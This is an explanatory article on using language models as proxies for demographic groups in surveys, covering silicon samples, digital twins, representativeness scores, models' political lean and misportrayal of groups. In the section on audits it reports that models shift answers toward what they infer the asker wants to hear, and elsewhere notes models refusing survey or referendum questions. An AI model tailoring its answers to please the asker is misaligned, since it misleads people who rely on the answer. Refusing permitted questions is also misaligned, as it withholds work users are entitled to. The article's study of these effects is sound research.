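# When a language model speaks for a demographic group: narrow views, false agreement and the limits of simulated representatives

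## What it means for a language model to speak for a group

A large language model is a program that takes some text and produces words likely to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In the early 2020s, social scientists began asking models to answer survey questions as if they were particular kinds of people, such as a Black Republican or a retired teacher, and comparing the answers with those of real respondents. Campaigns, companies and public bodies have since adopted the method, using simulated answers instead of collecting real ones. A model used this way is a proxy for the people it simulates.

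### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from loosely curated internet text. They adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until its predictions of the next token fit that text as well as possible. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". Software then picks a token at random, favouring the more probable ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

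A model's reply is a draw from a probability distribution. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on some question, a single run may print "no", while a thousand runs will print "yes" about 700 times. Researchers who want the distribution can repeat the prompt many times or, with openly available models, read the probabilities directly. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) read them directly in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They had models answer with a digit, and the digits for the permitted options accounted for more than 99% of the probability on average.

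Pre-training fits the 0.7 to text and not to a count of people, so a model's 70 to 30 split may differ from that of the population it seems to resemble. Someone who writes forty posts about parking can contribute forty times, while someone who never writes about it contributes nothing, however firm their view.

The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. After pre-training alone, a model given a list of instructions is likely to write more instructions. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions with good responses, including refusals of harmful requests. People then rate alternative replies, and the developers train the model toward the ones the raters prefer. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* that these ratings also pull the model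 toward the raters' values. To measure how post-training as a whole affects simulated people, they took six open models, each with and without post-training, and gave them 450 short prompts. In each prompt, a speaker states an identity, says that they like, dislike or are indifferent to some group, and starts to give an opinion of that group.

On identical prompts, the post-trained versions moralised in about 40% of completions, compared with 1% for the versions without post-training, and in two-thirds of cases they dropped the character to comment as an AI assistant. An explicit instruction not to do this helped a good deal. Even then, only about 9% of their completions contained anything negative about the group in question, compared with about a third for the versions without post-training, although a third of the prompts had stated a dislike. Most users want a chatbot to be polite, but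 politeness makes it harder to learn how many people dislike each other. Lyman and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should always prefer the versions without post-training, which can struggle with complex tasks. Their prompts were also deliberately bare, so the percentages are better evidence about post-training than about careful simulation.

### Default opinions, personas and models of real people

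A town council considering closing the high street to cars might want to know what the town's 3,000 adults think. It could use a language model for this in at least three ways, and people describe all of them as letting the model speak for the town.

It could type in the question without mentioning any group or person. The reply to such a prompt expresses the model's default opinions. Treating these as the town's opinions assumes that a blend of internet text and raters' preferences happens to match the views of its shopkeepers, drivers and parents with prams.

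A more careful council would write persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a 61-year-old woman who owns a shop and votes Conservative. With 3,000 of these, mixing age, occupation and party in the town's real proportions, the council would have a silicon sample, a set of simulated survey respondents. The personas can contain very little detail. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, produced different participants for simulated experiments by varying only a surname and a title such as Mr, Ms or Mx. However many prompts the council writes, no resident has told it anything about the high street. The traits are the only local information it supplies, and the model alone generates opinions from them.

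The council could instead start from real participants. It could interview 12 residents, four former pupils from each of the town's three schools, and give the transcripts to the model to build a digital twin of each resident. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines a twin as a language model combined with rich information about one person in order to mimic that person's behaviour. The information may be interviews, earlier survey answers or other records.

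A digital representative is a model with the narrower job of taking a particular person's part in a collective decision. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained representatives for a procedure in which three to five people in the United Kingdom look for common ground on a political question. Each participant writes an opinion, a separate model drafts a consensus statement, each participant criticises the draft, and the same model revises it. The representative writes one participant's criticism, based on that participant's opinion.

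Jarrett and colleagues judge a set of representatives by the payoffs participants can expect. For each decision procedure under consideration, they compare the payoffs expected when participants act for themselves with those expected when the models act for them, and they define the error as the largest gap. A representative can therefore phrase everything differently from the person and still have no error, provided it leads the group to an equally acceptable statement. In the experiment, another model estimated the payoffs, and participants did not rate the resulting statements. The simulations were meant to let designers try out decision procedures cheaply before real people used them, and Jarrett and colleagues explicitly do not advocate the models as substitutes for human accountability.

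Twelve twins, even excellent ones, answer for only twelve people. The council also wants to know what the other 2,988 residents think, so it asks the model, which has no interviews with any of them. The model's answers have to rest on general patterns from its training and on how the other residents resemble the twelve. Because of whom the council chose to interview, one prominent resemblance is which school a person went to.

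### What a survey would have supplied

The usual way to find out what residents think about closing a street is to ask a random sample of them. The survey first produces an opinion distribution, which is the share of the population that gives each possible answer, including "don't know". Pollsters call the result for the whole population the topline. They then break it down by subgroup, which often matters more. For example, two towns can have the same majority for closing the street, but the objectors may be scattered in one town and include every shopkeeper in the other.

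A simulation that gets the typical answer right can still miss both. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes a test of how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers. The Collective Intelligence Project, which developed the test, gives a model the group's demographics and some of its earlier answers, asks it to predict how the group will split on a new question, and compares the prediction with the real split.

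A random survey also comes with an estimate of how far its results may be off by chance. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, draws addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and recruits by letter, so nobody can volunteer, according to its *Q&A* on the future of polling. Because chance decides who gets the letter, statisticians can calculate how much the results would vary from one draw to another. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is at most about 0.98/√*n*. This gives 1.4 percentage points for the 5,119 respondents behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew reports 1.6 because it weights some answers more heavily than others, which makes the results less precise. A later Pew survey with 3,488 respondents had a margin of 1.8 points, according to *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*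 (2026). For a subgroup of 500 people, the simple formula gives 4.4 points.

In the town, a random sample of about 340 residents would reduce the margin of error to 5 points. A random sample of twelve would leave it at roughly 28, and the council did not draw its twelve at random from the whole town. The margin also covers only chance differences in who is selected. It does not account for badly worded questions or people who decline to take part, and the cumulative response rate for both Pew surveys was 3%.

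A silicon sample has nothing equivalent. If the council simulates 100,000 residents, the formula gives a margin of error of 0.3 points, but that margin measures only how closely the run approximates the model's own long-run answer. Simulating more residents does not shrink the gap between the model's answer and the town's, and the council can measure that gap only by comparing the output with answers from actual residents.

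### The founding study

The term "silicon sample" comes from *Out of One, Many* (2023) by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, most of them political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. The paper argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, contained many biases toward and against different groups, rather than the bias in one direction that critics of such models usually described. It also argued that the right prompt could select the bias of a given part of the population. The paper called how well this works "algorithmic fidelity", meaning how accurately the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output match those within real subpopulations.

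They set four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text, and they should be able to infer the simulated person's background from it. The text should also follow naturally from the prompt. The fourth and most demanding criterion is that the patterns linking opinions, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data.

For their prompts they used real people. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, records each respondent's race, gender, age, party, ideology, churchgoing and so on. Argyle and colleagues turned these records into short first-person backstories, one simulated subject per human respondent, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how that person had voted. There was a statistical reason for borrowing real backgrounds. Write *V* for a vote and *B* for a background. Left to itself, the model's overall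 vote share is

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) · P(*B*), summed over all backgrounds,

where P(*B*) is the mix of backgrounds implicit in its training text, which is not the mix in the electorate. Backstories from a nationally representative survey replace P(*B*) with the right proportions. They do nothing for P(*V* | *B*), the vote the model attaches to a given background. That has to be right already, and algorithmic fidelity is the claim that it is.

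For presidential elections it came out fairly close. The table gives the average probability of a vote for the Republican candidate.

| Election | GPT-3 silicon sample | ANES respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

The 2020 row is the hardest test because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, and it has the largest error. Across individuals, the correlation between simulated and reported votes was at least 0.90 in all three years. The backstories already included party and ideology, though, and those two facts are usually enough to guess an American's vote. The match was poor only for independents who lean to neither party, whose votes are also hard for humans to guess.

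Argyle and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on two harder tasks. In the first, GPT-3 predicted a person's answer to one ANES question from their answers to 11 others. The researchers then compared how strongly pairs of answers were associated in the human and simulated data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and found an average difference of 0.026. In the second, humans and GPT-3 listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. Judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of the GPT-3 lists, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

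Argyle and colleagues expected the model to match distributions, not individuals, and they mostly recommended it for preparatory work, such as trying out question wordings or finding relationships worth testing on people. They also wrote that once researchers had established fidelity in a domain, they could use such models where no human data existed. Much of the later interest is in that second use, but later comparisons with ANES data have been much less favorable.

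### Who uses proxies in 2026, and why

Using a model in place of survey respondents is attractive partly because it saves money and time. The word-list experiment cost Argyle and colleagues $29 in fees for GPT-3. Pew Research Center pays its respondents an average of $11 per survey, which for 5,119 people comes to about $56,000 before postage and staff. Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, a column for campaign professionals, imagines a campaign manager who asks a model the morning after a debate what undecided voters now think and gets a convincing answer within minutes. Porter objects that no voter gave that answer, and that a synthetic respondent is a prediction, possibly a useful one, of what someone with a certain profile might say.

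eWEEK reports that public institutions also use models to anticipate how rural voters might react to climate legislation, or a neighbourhood to new zoning rules. Some companies ask AI what the public thinks instead of surveying people, and survey researchers test questionnaires on simulated publics before fielding them. Political scientists are still checking the method against elections. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether silicon samples can mimic human respondents in polling before the 2026 US midterms. Pew's researchers oppose the method for now. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that synthetic surveys using digital twins estimate public opinion poorly.

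Campaign advisers have started to distinguish acceptable uses from reckless ones. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab whom Karpas (2026) interviewed for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, would rule out simulated focus groups for learning how people make sense of politics. For choosing a message or a position, Novelli would weigh how much damage a wrong choice would do and how closely the simulation follows real voters, which an improvised chatbot persona does least well and a digital twin does best. The risk is almost nil for internal brainstorming but high for a decision to enter a political alliance. By that standard, the council could reasonably use its model to draft questions for residents.

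## Whose opinions a model gives when no group is named

If the council asks its question about the high street without naming a group, the model's answer will probably resemble some residents' views more than others'. To find out whose views a model's answers resemble, researchers need questions that real people have already answered, a record of those people's ages, incomes and political parties, and a way to measure how far the model's answers are from theirs.

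### How the score works

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, defined a model's representativeness of a group as how close the model's distribution of opinions is to the group's. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. This suits surveys because the answer options usually run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". If a whole group answered "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" should count as closer than one that answered "not at all", but measures that ignore the order treat both as equally wrong.

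Suppose 100 people answer a question with four ordered options, and 10 choose the first option, 20 the second, 30 the third and 40 the fourth. The model gives the same options probabilities of 0%, 0%, 20% and 80%. To match the model, 10 people have to step from the first option to the second. The second option then holds 30 people, who all step to the third, and 40 of the 60 people there step to the fourth. That makes 80 steps for 100 people, a distance of 0.8. The largest possible distance on four options is 3, with the whole group at one end and the model at the other, so the score is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73.

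In general,

representativeness = the average, over all questions, of 1 − *W*(*D*model, *D*group) / (*N* − 1),

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions and *N* is the number of options. A perfect match scores 1. Santurkar and colleagues compare refusals separately, and they place a final hedging option such as "neither" at the midpoint of the others.

These scores mean little without something to compare them with. A model that gave every option 25% would score 0.83 against the same group, because an evenly spread answer is never very far from any group's. The model that scored 0.73 correctly identified the group's most popular answer, but it scored lower because it exaggerated how many people hold it.

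### The first measurements

The comparison came from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from 15 surveys of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, conducted between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 questions and the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. Some models had only been pre-trained, while others had also been trained on human feedback.

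None of the nine models matched US public opinion well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The models with only pre-training came closest to the opinions of moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. All nine poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

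The scores for two OpenAI models show what changed.

| Group | davinci (pre-training only) | text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The usual summary of this result is that human feedback made the models liberal. That's only half of it. The newer model is further from liberals than the older one was. It is further from everybody, and it has lost least ground with liberals and the well-off. (The comparison isn't a clean before and after, since the two models don't share the same pre-training.)

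The overall drop occurred because text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions, and hardly any real group is that unanimous. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each group's most common answer instead of the group's full spread of answers, it matched liberals and moderates well. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates Democrats' support for him. On religion, however, the same model sided with conservatives.

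Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in dozens of countries. They tested one model from Anthropic, their employer. Their similarity score ignores the order of the answer options, so their scores aren't comparable with OpinionQA's.

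The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but still differed greatly from them on some questions. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it. The model also gave a probability of less than 1% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of both Americans and Russians hold.

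Durmus and colleagues also translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to Russians' answers, even though a question in Russian might be expected to draw on text by Russians.

### Newer models

Those models are several generations old, but newer ones still lean towards Democrats. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put 1,540 American Trends Panel questions to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, using the same distance measure. Every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions. That is not far above half, but many of the questions hardly divide the parties. On the 293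 that divide them most, the share was 75% to 82%.

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), which uses the same 15 surveys as OpinionQA, warns that part of the measured error may be real change in public opinion since the surveys were conducted between 2017 and 2021. The same caveat applies to any new model tested on these surveys.

The ranking by country looks similar. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) scored how closely eight models matched opinion in 66 countries and regions on 144 World Values Survey questions, again using the formula of Santurkar and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. It was not especially close to Chinese opinion, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

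The effect of language has changed. When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.817 to 0.850. Switching to the local language helped in more than 82% of their 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method, though GPT-5 became very slightly worse for Germany. Better multilingual training may explain this, but the method also changed. Durmus and colleagues read the probabilities of answer letters, while Liu and colleagues had the models write out percentages for each option. A model asked for percentages may be predicting how some public would split rather than answering the question, and that task may be easier.

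*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared 840 responses to personal dilemmas by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with World Values Survey data from ten countries. Overall, the responses were more individualist than the survey answers, with the largest gap for Nigeria. They were less individualist only for Japan, apparently because the models reproduced a traditional picture of the country that its survey respondents no longer fit. Writing in the local language made Claude's responses more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but did not change GPT-5.4's.

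A model's political lean depends a good deal on what researchers ask it to do. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in for voters, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. All 66 models fell in one narrow region left of the parliament's centre, whichever country they came from. The answers of flagship models from different developers were more alike than those of politicians within a single party.

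Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote. One model refused nearly every time. Most of the other eight agreed most with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of voters in 97.9% of the referendums, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so in 60.4%. Since the referendums go back to 2021, some models' training text may have included the results, so the 97.9% is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 can predict how an electorate will vote.

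Longer tasks also give mixed results. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses multi-turn role-play, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and Grok's average was not distinguishable from zero. But *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, reports that when researchers in Sweden had six models write about 107 political issues before the 2026 election, the texts favoured no party and mostly fell near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was again the exception, on migration, crime and gender. The Swedish result doesn't contradict the American ones, because the middle of Swedish politics may well be left of the middle of American politics, and a model can write balanced essays while choosing the Democratic option whenever it answers a multiple-choice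 question.

### Where the lean comes from

The training text is the most obvious possible cause. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the models they tested with only pre-training had strikingly similar profiles, even across two companies, and suggested that these models all imitate much the same pool of internet writers. The Anthropic model in GlobalOpinionQA was pre-trained mostly on English text.

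This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody retrained those models on different text. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. It further trained existing models on left-leaning material about one narrow subject, then asked them OpinionQA's questions. Answers about gun policy, family, sexual harassment and economic inequality moved substantially, whether the extra material was about the economy or music. If text about music can change answers about guns, then training data doesn't have to state an opinion for a model to pick it up. The model can learn what sort of person writes this way about music, and what such people tend to think about other things.

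The amount of text from a country can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues found surprisingly high scores for Slovakia and Mongolia, though neither accounts for much of the text on the internet, and DeepSeek-R1 handles Chinese well without giving especially Chinese answers.

The people who rate replies in post-training may also influence whose opinions a model gives. OpenAI had reported that its raters were mostly young, largely Southeast Asian or white, and often college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues found that this was consistent with which groups' opinions OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled and which they didn't. The match is suggestive, but they didn't treat it as proof, because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models.

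Two other results count against raters being the main cause. AI21's feedback-trained model had roughly the same profile as the models without such training. Durmus and colleagues compared versions of their model with different amounts of feedback training and were surprised to find that the amount made no strong difference to whose opinions the model resembled. Their raters were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. But Barmettler cites work by Faulborn and colleagues in which models began near the political centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. So post-training probably matters, but it combines example replies, ratings and written rules, and these studies don't separate their effects.

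Anthropic, the developer of the GlobalOpinionQA model, trained it partly on a written list of principles. The list included instructions to consider perspectives from outside the United States and principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The model's answers were still closest to those of Americans and similar publics. A general instruction to consider other perspectives evidently doesn't give a model knowledge of specific opinions, such as the view of the economy held by 83% of Russians.

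Developers also decide how far a model should take sides. Bastiaan Bruinsma, a researcher on the Swedish study, told Chalmers University of Technology that most companies seem to aim for neutral and inoffensive text, while Musk has said that Grok should be more in line with his own views. The study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), found that most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues.

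Neutrality, like politeness, makes a model a worse proxy. Suppose half the town strongly supports closing the high street and half strongly opposes it. If the council's model picks the middle of five options every time, its answer is inoffensive but matches no resident's opinion.

### Whether picking a letter reveals an opinion

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and critics doubt that a model's choice of letter reveals anything stable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made the best-known objection about the order of options. According to the summary in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), models' survey answers depend strongly on how the options are ordered and labelled, and adjusting for this brings the options closer to being equally likely.

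A model that chooses answers at random can get a high representativeness score. The uniform model in the worked example scored 0.83, and it would score 1 against a group that was split evenly. Such a model will seem to represent whichever groups are most evenly divided, even though its answers reflect no opinions. Random answering could explain part of the OpinionQA results for pre-training-only models, whose scores barely differ between groups (davinci's run from 0.768 to 0.792 across the whole range of political ideology). It can't explain the results for text-davinci-003, whose answers were about as far from uniform as answers can be.

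Röttger and colleagues criticized the practice of forcing models to choose an answer. They studied the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt and with whether the model had to choose an option at all, a result they compared to a spinning arrow. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that most studies of models' values require a categorical answer, so the objection applies well beyond this quiz.

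This objection has decent replies. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and different prompt templates, and their findings held. Barmettler cites a 2026 analysis by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in political scores and the phrasing explained under 2%. The lean also appears in some tests that involve no lettered answers, such as the role-play in *PoliticsBench*, though not in the Swedish essays.

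Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that a model's answers can vary considerably with phrasing. They used ten survey questions that place countries on a map of values, with one axis running from traditional to secular and the other from survival to self-expression. They put each question to 12 models under 30 wordings, and repeated one wording with ten random seeds to measure chance variation. In 49 of 117 model-question pairs, the combined variation from wording and chance exceeded the spread between models. A warmer or blunter tone in the instructions could move a model by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

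They divided by the spread between models, so the ratio comes out high if all the models give similar answers, even if every model is a long way from Egypt. The result therefore undermines claims that one model is more Western than another, and on that point it conflicts with the figures Barmettler cites. It casts much less doubt on the lean the models share. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including four Chinese ones, fell in the half that stresses self-expression. The other two refused too many questions to be placed. Llama 3.1 would not answer about homosexuality or abortion, and a model built for Arabic speakers would not answer about national pride.

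Another objection is that a model's answers may depend on who it assumes is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their 500 most partisan questions with a short preamble in which the asker claims to be a conservative Republican and wants the model's view. The share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model given a bare survey question already assumes the asker is an academic or a pollster who would like a liberal answer, and adjusts its answer to suit. When they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, even with no preamble.

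A model's account of why it answered as it did is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the asymmetry must also come from a ceiling effect, since a model already close to Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move closer. The large swing to the right is still a solid result, and it means that a model's default opinions aren't fixed. Other facts about the user seem to affect the answers much less. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a user's stated ideology moved the answers of every model tested, while race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. Real users may reveal their politics without meaning to, because chatbots can remember earlier conversations. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that audits typically leave this out.

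It hardly matters to the council whether the model leans liberal or adapts its answers to suit an imagined pollster, because a clerk who types in a question with no other context gets the same answer in either case. It matters more that a councillor who mentions being a Conservative may get a different answer, and that both may report that they asked the AI what the town thinks.

### Why a good match with the average is not enough

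Suppose the default answer from the council's model happens to match the town exactly. One resident in ten keeps a shop. Of the shopkeepers, 80% oppose closing the high street, compared with 40% of everyone else, so both the town and the model show 44% opposition. On this yes-or-no question, the model's representativeness is 1 for the whole town, 0.96 for residents without shops, and 0.64 for the shopkeepers, who have the most to lose.

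Adjusting the default answer can't fix this, because a single distribution can't match two groups that disagree. A distribution that matches the overall result will be closest to the largest groups and to those whose views happen to be average. It can badly misrepresent a small group with almost no effect on the overall score. Judging a model by whether it picks the winning side is even cruder. The majorities in Barmettler's 48 referendums ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%, and picking the winning side in the closest one gives no weight to nearly half of the voters.

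Conversely, a high score for a group doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned something about it. Liu and colleagues checked for this by measuring how well the plain average of all countries' answers matched each country's answers. For most countries, the average was a closer match than DeepSeek-R1. This was true even of Chile, which had one of the model's highest scores, largely because Chileans' answers are close to the world average.

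Asking a model about each group separately doesn't guarantee accurate answers for each group, even if the combined answers match the whole population. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three imaginary models of a population made up of three groups. All three reproduce the overall distribution exactly, so checking only that distribution would not reveal their errors. One gives every group the same opinions, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third has the right amount of difference but assigns it to the wrong groups.

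Some of the strongest models of 2026 still sometimes give the national figure when asked about a specific group. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on 382 cases in which a group's answers differed from the national figure by more than sampling noise. The models gave exactly the national figure for the group in 14% to 20% of these cases. Santurkar and colleagues found that persona prompts brought only modest improvements and left the gaps between well and poorly represented groups in place.

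## How a model portrays a group it is told to belong to

The council can ask for the shopkeepers' view directly with a persona prompt, such as one telling the model that it is a 61-year-old woman who owns a shop. The reply will probably change. But shopkeepers and their customers may have different ideas of what a shopkeeper thinks, and the model may well produce the customers' idea.

### The outsider's version of an opinion

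Misportrayal means describing a group as outsiders imagine it rather than as its members describe themselves. A model can do this even when it gets the numbers right. Suppose 80% of simulated shopkeepers oppose closing the high street, the same share as among the town's real shopkeepers. The simulated shopkeepers explain that small shops are the heart of the community and can't survive without passing trade, while the real ones may mostly want to know where delivery vans will stop in the morning. A council that checked only the percentages would miss this difference. If it acted on the simulated reasons, it would offer the shopkeepers a tax rebate when they wanted a loading bay.

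*Large language models cannot replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) quotes a model's answer about immigration in the voice of a person with impaired vision. The speaker concedes that they can't visually observe the US-Mexican border or read statistics, then calls for fair and just policies. Plenty of blind people want fair immigration policies, so the opinion may be accurate, but the preamble is a sighted person's idea of how a blind person would introduce it.

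Readers are not good at spotting misportrayals. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) points out that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. If readers are outside the group, a misportrayal can therefore meet Argyle and colleagues' goal of simulated text that readers can't tell from human text. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants compared ten AI-written user profiles with ten by human-computer interaction specialists who had little experience of writing them. They found the AI profiles clearer, more consistent and more informative, but also more stereotypical.

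### Why a label may lead to outsiders' text

Wang and colleagues argue that models misportray groups because of how developers train them. Most text doesn't identify its author's race, age or disabilities. A blind woman who posts advice about boilers usually doesn't mention that she is blind, so a model can learn about boilers from her post but not about what blind women think. Exceptions include memoirs and articles whose author has a name that suggests which group they belong to.

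In training text, the words "a blind person" often come from sighted people writing about blind people. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, which outsiders have mostly described in medical terms, while autistic people's own accounts are rarer. A model given a persona prompt continues with the language that usually surrounds the group's label, so if outsiders wrote most of that language, the model describes the group as outsiders do.

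Small groups are especially likely to be mentioned mostly by outsiders. If one person in a hundred belongs to a group, and each member mentions it ten times as often as each outsider does, there are 99 mentions by outsiders for every 10 by members, so outsiders account for about 91% of the total.

Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be as likely as members to name an identity, but they did not count how often each group does so. They expect newer models to have the same problem as long as developers train them in the same way. They do not extend this prediction to a model trained on a dataset that recorded its writers' identities.

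### The test with 3,200 people

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans online. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered as themselves, and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. The identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. Four models from 2023 then answered each question 100 times from the perspective of each identity. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developer had removed moralising replies from its training examples.

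Everyone answered a question about what it is like to have the identity in American society today, and two political questions. The researchers chose the political questions because earlier survey data suggested that opinions on them differed most along that dimension of identity. For race and gender, the researchers also included annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic.

The researchers used six measures to compare whether the model's answers were closer to the members' answers or the imitators'. Two counted shared words and word pairs. Two compared meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. The other two compared where answers fell on a five-point scale, such as how hard they made life in the group sound. The researchers first deleted phrases like "as a woman" because keeping them would have made the comparison trivial.

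On the questions about life in the group and about politics, the models' answers were often closer to the imitators' than to the members'. This happened with groups including White people, women, non-binary people, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. The evidence was weakest on the annotation tasks, where members and imitators also differed least. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't make most groups sound much more liberal than the members themselves did, despite the models' liberal reputation.

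When the identity was a race, or a race combined with a gender, imitators' answers about hardship made life sound harder than members' answers did, and the models made it sound harder still. GPT-4 exaggerated more for White men and women than for Black men and women, so misportrayal isn't confined to minorities. The cause remains unclear, because a model that overstated everyone's difficulties for some unrelated reason would also give answers closer to the imitators' than to the members'.

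Another reason for caution is that in many cases the answers of human members and imitators didn't differ significantly, so a model being closer to one set than the other doesn't mean much. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women.

Some participants also seem to have used chatbots. One researcher read the answers about life in four of the groups and judged that a language model had probably written 8 of the 100 imitations of women, but none of the women's own answers. For non-binary people the figures were 6 imitators and 2 members. Those answers stayed in the data. A handful of them hardly moves an average, but two of the six measures look for the single nearest human answer, and an answer that a chatbot wrote may well be the nearest to another chatbot's. This could have inflated the result for women and non-binary people. (For men and millennials the imbalance ran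 the other way.)

The finding about diversity is firmer. On every question, all four models' answers varied less than those of human group members on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. Models speaking as non-binary people repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of others ignoring their pronouns, while one human participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less probable tokens more often, didn't fix this. GPT-4 was producing gibberish by a temperature of 1.4, and even then its answers matched human variety only in word choice.

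### Names instead of labels

If demographic labels are the problem, using names instead might avoid it. Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with an instruction to speak exactly like Darnell Pierre, and did the same with seven other names. Names often appear next to text that their owners wrote, so by the training-text argument they should lead to more authentic answers. They generally did for Black men and women, except for Black men on Llama-2. Names helped less for White men and women.

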